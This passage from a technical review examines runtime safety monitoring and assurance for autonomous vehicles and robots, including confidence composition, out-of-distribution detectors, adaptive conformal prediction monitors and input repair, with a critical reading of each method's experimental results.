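The bounds for the product assume that the two verification assumptions are independent once the combined confidence is known. Ruchkin and colleagues found this approximately true in their experiments, and call it conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of failure. But when both assumptions must hold, a shared cause is what makes the product conservative. Suppose rain spoils both tyre grip and the camera, and each is bad on 10% of days. Both are good on 81% of days if the bad days are independent, but on 90% if they are the same days,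 so the product is too low. A shared cause is dangerous for redundant sensors, where one working sensor is enough. If each sensor fails on 10% of days and they always fail together, at least one works on 90% of days, but assuming independence gives 99%.

The number of assumptions is a harder limit. The team proved its error bounds for two assumptions and says that extending them to three or more is mathematically challenging. The product of the confidences also shrinks with each added assumption. If each of the 1,000 items of evidence in DARPA's target were an independent assumption with a confidence of 99.9%, the product would be about 37%, and the alarm would be on almost constantly.

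The method also requires that assumption failures predict accidents, which they did in the experiments. When an assumption failed, the car still succeeded in only 18% of cases, and the vehicle stayed safe in only 6%. These figures can substitute for e1 + e2. Adding the product's error for the assumptions themselves (0.087 and 0.109) gives error limits of about 0.27 for the car and 0.17 for the vehicle. The measured errors, 0.129 and 0.107, are within these limits.

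But the steeper hill and the stuck fin are severe disturbances, chosen because they would matter. The racing car in the hallway is a less favorable example. With the reflective surfaces covered, a monitor that predicted a crash whenever safety could not be proved would have been wrong about the unverified networks nine times in ten. Verifiers are conservative, and the more conservative they are, the less reliably the loss of a guarantee indicates danger. One way around this is to predict safety directly, as Lin and Lee later recommended.

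### Estimating the risk directly

Two other teams in the DARPA programme had already used a more direct method. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) starts from a bow-tie diagram, which shows the threats that can lead to a loss of control, the accidents that can follow, and the barriers in between. In the paper's simulated car, the threats are pedestrians and other vehicles, the first barrier is a neural network that should slow the car in time, and the second is an automatic emergency brake. The estimated accident rate is the rate of threats multiplied by each barrier's chance of failing. For example, with a hypothetical one threat a minute, a network that fails in 10% of cases and a brake that fails in 20%, the estimate is 0.02 collisions a minute. The barriers' chances of failing change during the drive with the weather, camera faults and the output of a monitor for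 unfamiliar images.

Over 608 simulated scenes, the changing estimate fitted the observed collisions better than a single fixed rate, even though Hartsell and colleagues computed the fixed rate with hindsight. The changing estimate was too high when it exceeded one collision a minute. The simulated car crashed 0.829 times a minute on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about cars that crash once in many years. The team notes that rare accidents would need a different sampling method.

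ReSonAte multiplies chances of failure, so a shared cause makes its risk estimate too low. Including conditions such as the weather helps, but only with shared causes that someone has thought of. Unlike confidence composition, the method needs no verified model, but it needs a list of hazards and enough simulated accidents to learn from.

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, estimate the probability that a taxiing aircraft is within two metres of the centreline. They use a dynamic Bayesian network, which updates a probability distribution over the aircraft's position at each step from the image, the neural network's estimates and the previous position. It can also predict about two seconds ahead. If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the claim no longer holds. The team chose that threshold with its industrial partners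 to balance the risk of leaving the runway against the risk of stopping too often.

In one test, the aircraft's neural network, trained on images taken in clear weather, flew a simulator under an overcast sky. Its position estimates revealed 1% of the real departures from the two-metre limit. The Bayesian model detected 99% of them, but also raised false alarms in 20% of the cases where the aircraft was within the limit. That is a strong result for a simple model, though Asaadi and colleagues say their validation was not exhaustive.

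### Confidence in the argument itself

All these numbers describe a machine at a particular moment, and engineers can check them against records. After a monitor has output 0.8 a thousand times, they can count how often it was right. But a regulator deciding whether to approve the machine needs to know how far to believe the assurance case as a whole. Lee's group has also worked on that problem, where the numbers are much harder to check.

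The NASA study *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve such techniques, two of them co-authored by Lee. In the one by Ayoub, Chang, Sokolsky and Lee, a reviewer judges both how sufficient and how insufficient each piece of evidence is, and fixed rules carry these judgements up to the top claim. Asking for both is meant to counter the reviewer's tendency to look only for confirmation. The other, by Duan, Rayadurgam, Heimdahl, Sokolsky and Lee, divides an opinion about evidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one, and computes opinions about the claims from these.

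Graydon and Holloway reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed them to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve methods, including both of Lee's. A common fault was that a method could mask missing or contrary evidence. For example, if a case covers 21 hazards, with confidence of 0.95 for twenty and no evidence for the last, simple averaging still gives about 0.90. A safety engineer would ignore the average and investigate the last hazard.

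Graydon and Holloway also found very little evidence that any of the methods works. Only two had been tried on people, one in an experiment with 31 master's students and the other in a survey of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation. The rest, including Lee's, were supported by examples with plausible answers. They concluded that such methods need further validation before anyone recommends them for deciding whether to put a critical system into service. The criticism seems fair, and Ayoub and colleagues had acknowledged that safety arguments often violate their method's assumption that the evidence is independent.

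Nine years later, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), who are outside Lee's group, replied in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. They defend expressing confidence in numbers with an example from the Bay of Pigs invasion, when decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. They also acknowledge that the Challenger disaster supports the other side, because managers relied on risk estimates that were far too optimistic.

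Bloomfield and Rushby earlier calculated confidence in a claim by multiplying the confidence in each supporting claim, or by adding up the doubts. Adding up the doubts gives the same bound used above to get 0.60 for the two monitors. They no longer recommend either method for general use, because confidence in the top claim always came out very low and hardly depended on the argument. Their new method takes into account why a claim has several supports. If testing and code analysis both address the same worry, the second should raise confidence, but multiplication lowers it.

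They say that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect the new method. Much of the protection comes from requiring reviewers to establish that the argument is logically sound, and to resolve every unfinished claim, before they calculate anything. The hazard with no evidence would stop the review at that stage. This answers the charge of masking, but mostly by making the review rely less on the number. Avoiding known counterexamples also does not replace the controlled experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway had asked for.

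## Unfamiliar inputs and unsafe situations

A neural network's test results support an assurance case only for inputs like those in the tests. Lee's group therefore spent several years building detectors for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data. When a detector raised an alarm, the network would abstain from deciding. In 2025 Lin and Lee argued that researchers should stop relying on this approach.

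### Measuring how strange an input is

A network can learn to identify how an image has been rotated, stretched or shifted. Because it learns this from the training images, it tends to be less accurate on images of another kind. In *iDECODe*, Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2022) used this drop in accuracy to detect unfamiliar images. iDECODe applies several random transformations to a new image, has the network identify each one, and adds up the errors to score how strange the image is.

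A raw score means little, so iDECODe ranks it among the scores of familiar images that the team held out of training:

p = (held-out scores at least as high + 1) / (held-out scores + 1)

If 2 of 99 held-out scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 3/100, and an alarm with a threshold of 0.05 goes off. This is a form of conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out data to give predictions or alarms a guaranteed error rate. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it triggers a false alarm at most 5% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the score cannot distinguish OOD inputs from familiar ones. The detector's ability to catch OOD inputs depends entirely on the score, and no theorem guarantees how many it will catch.

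Kaur and colleagues trained one version on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. With the threshold set to accept 90% of familiar images, it flagged 94% of pictures of house numbers but only 49% of images from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other things. The method was competitive with the best of its time, and such a gap is typical because unfamiliar images are harder to detect when they resemble the training data.

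A sequence of images can be abnormal even when each image looks normal, as when a camera freezes on an ordinary picture of a road. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) therefore scores windows of 16 consecutive frames. Its network has to identify whether a clip has been played at double speed, shuffled, reversed, reversed only in its second half, or left unchanged. CODiT repeats this with several random choices from these options, computes a p-value for each, and combines the p-values by Fisher's method. For two p-values with product t, the combined value is t(1 − ln t). With an alarm threshold of 0.05, two p-values of 0.06 would not set off an alarm separately, but their combined value of 0.024 would.

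In simulated drives with artificial weather, CODiT flagged 98% of foggy windows and 95% of night-time ones, while again accepting 90% of normal windows. The best earlier detectors flagged 28% and 72%, respectively. In snow, one of them did better than CODiT, flagging nearly 100% of windows compared with 86%. CODiT also used stride recordings to separate patients with neurodegenerative diseases from healthy people better than a simple baseline did.

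CODiT's limit on false alarms applies to a single window. Extending it to a whole drive would require a fresh held-out set for every window, which is too slow, so the team reused the same sets. The proof also assumes that the combined p-values are independent, which is doubtful because they all describe the same window. In a test on clips of real cars, the false alarm rate still matched the chosen limit on average. But a 5% limit is high for a car, because with a new window at every frame and 30 frames a second, it allows an average of 1.5 false alarms per second on an ordinary road.

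### Why Lin and Lee changed course

In *Monitor and Recover*, Lin and Lee call the usual approach to out-of-distribution inputs "detect and abstain". They object that such an input does not always cause a failure, that unnecessary alarms cause harm, and that abstaining does not work when no human can step in.

The evidence for the claim about failures comes from a companion paper, *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, by Lin, Lee and seven colleagues. They used cartpole, a standard exercise in which a controller pushes a cart left and right to balance a pole on it. The pole must stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 time steps.

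The team wrote this rule in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. A rule in STL gives each path a robustness value, which is positive if the path satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it. Here the value is the smallest margin at any step, the lesser of 12 minus the tilt and 2.4 minus the cart's distance from the centre. If the pole never tilts more than 5 degrees and the cart never strays more than 0.4 units, the margins are 7 and 2, so the value is 2. (Comparing degrees with distances is somewhat arbitrary, and a designer could rescale them.)

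The team trained a small network to control one version of cartpole, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass, running 100 simulations for each setting. On average the controller coped with changes in mass, but it did worse under stronger gravity and with some pole lengths. The team also computed how likely each path was under the training conditions. In many settings this likelihood dropped sharply while the robustness value stayed high, so an out-of-distribution detector would have raised alarms although the pole was in no danger of falling.

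This refutes the idea that an unfamiliar input always means an unsafe situation. It doesn't show how often one occurs without the other in a real vehicle. It also doesn't show that anyone can predict safety, because the team computed the robustness values from paths already taken.

Unsafe situations can also arise from familiar inputs. In the team's later experiments, simulated cars sometimes came too close to obstacles under the same conditions they had trained in, which even a perfect OOD detector would not have flagged.

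### Alarms in a children's hospital

Lin and Lee illustrate the harm done by needless alarms with hospitals, where bedside monitors sound so often that staff respond slowly or not at all. They cite Pugh, Ruchkin and colleagues (2022), *Evaluating Alarm Classifiers with High-confidence Data Programming*, which Lee co-authored. It used data from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where researchers had filmed 551 hours of care for 100 children and reviewed 9,547 clinical alarms. Five types of alarm, concerning blood oxygen, breathing and heart rate, made up 58% of the total, and 54% of the alarms of these types were invalid, meaning that they misreported the patient's condition. A hospital could have suppressed 81% of the low-oxygen alarms.

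Pugh and colleagues wanted to estimate how well software can suppress such alarms, but without having to label thousands of them by hand. They interviewed two paediatricians for an hour each and turned their advice into 62 simple rules, such as treating an alarm of under five seconds as suppressible. A statistical model weighed the rules against each other and gave each alarm a label with a confidence level. The team used the confident labels to calculate ranges for the share of unimportant alarms that a suppression system would silence and the share of important ones that it would let through.

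The ranges contained the true results, taken from the manual review, in all 15 comparisons. However, the model used the true proportion of suppressible alarms as an input, which came from the same manual review that the method is meant to replace. When the model assumed equal proportions instead, full agreement fell to 11 of 15. Under a requirement to let through 90% of important alarms, the method chose a low-oxygen threshold of 92, compared with 91 from the manual labels. For low heart rate, with only 79 alarms to learn from, it chose 114, compared with 103.

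The study documents many useless alarms, but it relies on earlier research for alarm fatigue and its dangers and does not measure harm to patients. Another group's *Weakly Supervised Classification of Vital Sign Alerts as Real or Artifact* (2022) also assumes that false alarms tire staff and compromise safety. The comparison with hospitals fits best where a person, such as a safety driver, receives the alarms. A backup controller doesn't get tired, but a false alarm that triggers it causes a needless stop, which is a nuisance and, on a busy road, a hazard.

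The argument against abstaining is strongest when the machine lacks the kind of fallback that runtime assurance provides. If a steering network abstains halfway round a bend and no backup controller can take over, abstaining has not made the vehicle safer.

### A monitor for safety itself

The monitor in the companion paper instead predicts whether the machine is about to break a safety rule, whatever its inputs look like. At each time step, a neural network takes the last five states of the car (position, speed and heading) and predicts the next five. The monitor then computes the STL robustness value of the predicted path. If the rule is to stay more than 0.3 metres from every wall, and the predicted path is 0.5 metres from a wall at its closest point, the value is 0.2.

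The prediction may be too optimistic, so the monitor requires a margin. It records how far past predictions overstated the robustness value and sets the margin so that about 90% of those errors fall within it. A predicted value of 0.2 raises an alarm if the margin is 0.25, but not if it is 0.15.

Ordinary conformal prediction would calculate the margin once, from held-out data, and assume that later errors follow the same pattern. Distribution shift breaks that assumption. The monitor therefore uses adaptive conformal prediction, a method by Gibbs and Candès that adjusts the margin as errors come in. Five steps after each prediction, the monitor can compute the actual robustness value. If the prediction overstated it by more than the margin, that counts as a miss. The permitted error rate then changes by the rule

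δ(next) = δ(now) + γ(δ − e),

where δ is the target error rate, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and e is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The team used δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. Starting from 0.1, a miss lowers the permitted rate to 0.1 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.0955, so the margin must now cover 90.45% of recorded errors instead of 90%. A success raises the permitted rate by only 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss, and the long-run miss rate settles at one in ten.

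A wider margin catches more violations but also causes more false alarms. The monitor therefore saves the stretches of driving where its prediction was badly wrong. The team groups similar stretches and trains an extra predictor for each group, and the monitor uses the predictor that best fits the current situation. The team keeps the original predictor because one retrained on corners got worse on straight sections.

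### Results on two simulated cars

The team tested the monitor on a simulated small F1Tenth (F1/10) racing car, steered by one of the 21-ray controllers from the hallway verification study. They removed LiDAR rays or added noise. In a second simulation, a race car trained with one other vehicle on the track drove with up to five. The table gives recall (the share of violations for which the monitor raised an alarm), then precision (the share of alarms that were correct).

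| Method | Five LiDAR rays missing | Strong LiDAR noise | Five other cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction with no margin | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.71 |
| Conformal | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.67 |
| Robust conformal | 0.45 / 0.87 | 0.63 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.71 |
| Adaptive conformal | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.97 / 0.54 |
| Adaptive conformal with retraining | 0.94 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

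The full method had the highest recall in all three settings. It also gave earlier warnings. When rays were missing, it gave an average of 4.75 steps' notice out of a possible five, compared with 3.11 without retraining.

When rays were missing, nearly all the improvement came from retraining, which raised recall from 0.56 to 0.94 but lowered precision from 0.92 to 0.76. The adaptive margin alone did no better than the ordinary one. The team ran the retraining for thousands of passes through the data, and it requires recorded errors from the new conditions. A car that loses five rays for the first time therefore has only the adaptive margin and misses nearly half the violations.

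The results for robust conformal prediction, an earlier method that tolerates a limited amount of shift, look odd. Its margin should be at least as wide as the ordinary one calculated from the same data, yet under the F1Tenth car's training conditions it covered only 41% of errors, while the ordinary margin covered 92%. The team attributes the failure to shifts larger than the method allows, but those would hurt the ordinary margin too. I would put little weight on the robust method's figures of 0.77 and 0.71 with five other cars until someone explains the discrepancy.

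More importantly, the experiments include no OOD detector, so they don't test Lin and Lee's main claim, that monitoring safety directly causes fewer needless alarms. With five other cars, about two in five of the new monitor's alarms were false. That may well be better than an OOD detector, which would presumably raise alarms constantly because of the extra cars, but the rate is still far too high to solve hospitals' problem with needless alarms.

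### How much the guarantee promises

Adaptive conformal prediction works under any distribution shift, which is a real advance on methods that assume little or none. The guarantee is an average over time, though. Over T steps, the share of predictions whose error stays within the margin is at least

1 − δ − (δ + γ)/(Tγ),

which with the team's settings is 0.9 − 21/T. Over 200 steps, the longest that an F1Tenth run lasted, that comes to only about 0.795, and over 1,000 steps to about 0.879. Raising γ to 0.05 would bring the 200-step figure up to 0.885, but the margin would then jump about after every miss.

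An average also doesn't show when the misses happen. In the experiments, safety rates dropped suddenly where driving was difficult, such as at sharp corners. A monitor that was wrong at every corner could still meet its target if it was right on every straight section.

The safety theorem is narrower, applying only to periods in which the monitor raises no alarm. In such a period, the predicted value exceeds the margin. If the prediction also overstates the true value by no more than the margin, the true value must be positive and the car is safe. The theorem gives no guarantee after an alarm, and even on an endless drive without alarms it allows a violation in up to 10% of the monitored windows.

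The monitor also requires error-free data on the car's state, the map and the obstacles. The team deliberately assumed this to separate safety monitoring from perception. The assumption is harmless in a simulator, but it leaves out much of the difficulty of monitoring a real car. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the predicted path looks safe. The "actual" value computed five steps later also looks safe, because it comes from the same faulty data, so the margin never widens.

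### Repairing the input

The "recover" half of Lin and Lee's proposal is to change unfamiliar data until the network can handle them. In *DC4L*, Lin, Jang and colleagues (2023) built SuperStAR, which does this for images. It measures the brightness, contrast and disorder of a batch of images and picks a correction, such as removing noise or evening out the contrast. It then checks whether the batch has moved closer to a set of clean images, and repeats. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for moving the batch closer to the clean images and a penalty for altering the images too much. A separate classifier stops it when correction is unlikely to help.

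SuperStAR's best result on ImageNet-C, a standard set of artificially damaged photographs, was for shot noise, a kind of graininess. It raised a standard classifier's accuracy by 14.21 points, from 28.6% to 42.8%. The classifier scores 74.5% on clean images, so SuperStAR recovered a little under a third of the accuracy lost to the noise. Gains reached 9.81 points on combinations of two kinds of damage and 8.25 points on another image set.

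However, accuracy fell by 1 to 2 points on snowy images and by up to 1.2 points on frosty ones. Removing grain is well understood, but no filter can restore the part of a road sign that a snowflake covers. The method also needs the damage to last long enough for it to collect a batch of images and respond, and Lin and colleagues list speed of response among its limitations. They tested it on classifying photographs, so its effect on a moving vehicle is unknown.

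### The case for keeping OOD detection

An OOD detector works on the raw camera image and needs neither a safety rule nor the true position of any object. It can therefore check whether the state estimates are reliable, which the safety monitor's predictions assume. If fog makes the camera unreliable, the detector can flag the estimates as suspect before anyone relies on a prediction based on them. In an assurance case, the detector would support the claim that perception is working within its tested range, and the safety monitor would support the claim that the car will stay clear of obstacles in the near future.

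Unfamiliar conditions do sometimes lead to failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports a robot controller that covered an object successfully in 98% of trials under familiar conditions and 3% under unfamiliar ones. For that robot, an out-of-distribution (OOD) alarm would have predicted failure very well. The paper also reports that a monitor designed to detect inconsistent behaviour over time caught only 12% of failures in which the robot consistently did the wrong thing. Monitoring behaviour instead of inputs can therefore miss failures too.

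Lin and Lee's criticism was not entirely new either. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, cites an earlier conference paper titled "Out-of-distribution detection is not all you need". That title seems about right, since the cartpole result is a good reason not to treat an OOD alarm as an emergency but gives little reason to switch the detector off.

### Work since mid-2025

Other researchers have worked on parts of the problem. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) deals with calibrated safety predictions for systems that steer by images, where assuming known states causes the most trouble. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) combines a prediction model with conformal prediction to monitor test flights. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses robust conformal prediction to plan a safe path when traffic density or visibility differs from the training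 data.

*RoboMonitor* (2026) is the most direct test of monitoring followed by recovery on a physical machine. Its monitor checks a robot as it works and, when it detects a failure, starts a recovery routine that engineers prepared in advance. In 40 real trials of packing reels, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures and the robot recovered from 13. No false alarm triggered a recovery, and the robot completed 35 of the trials. Each check took about a fifth of a second, and the monitor responded to failures that had already begun, which is soon enough for a dropped reel but too late for a car that has to act before a collision.
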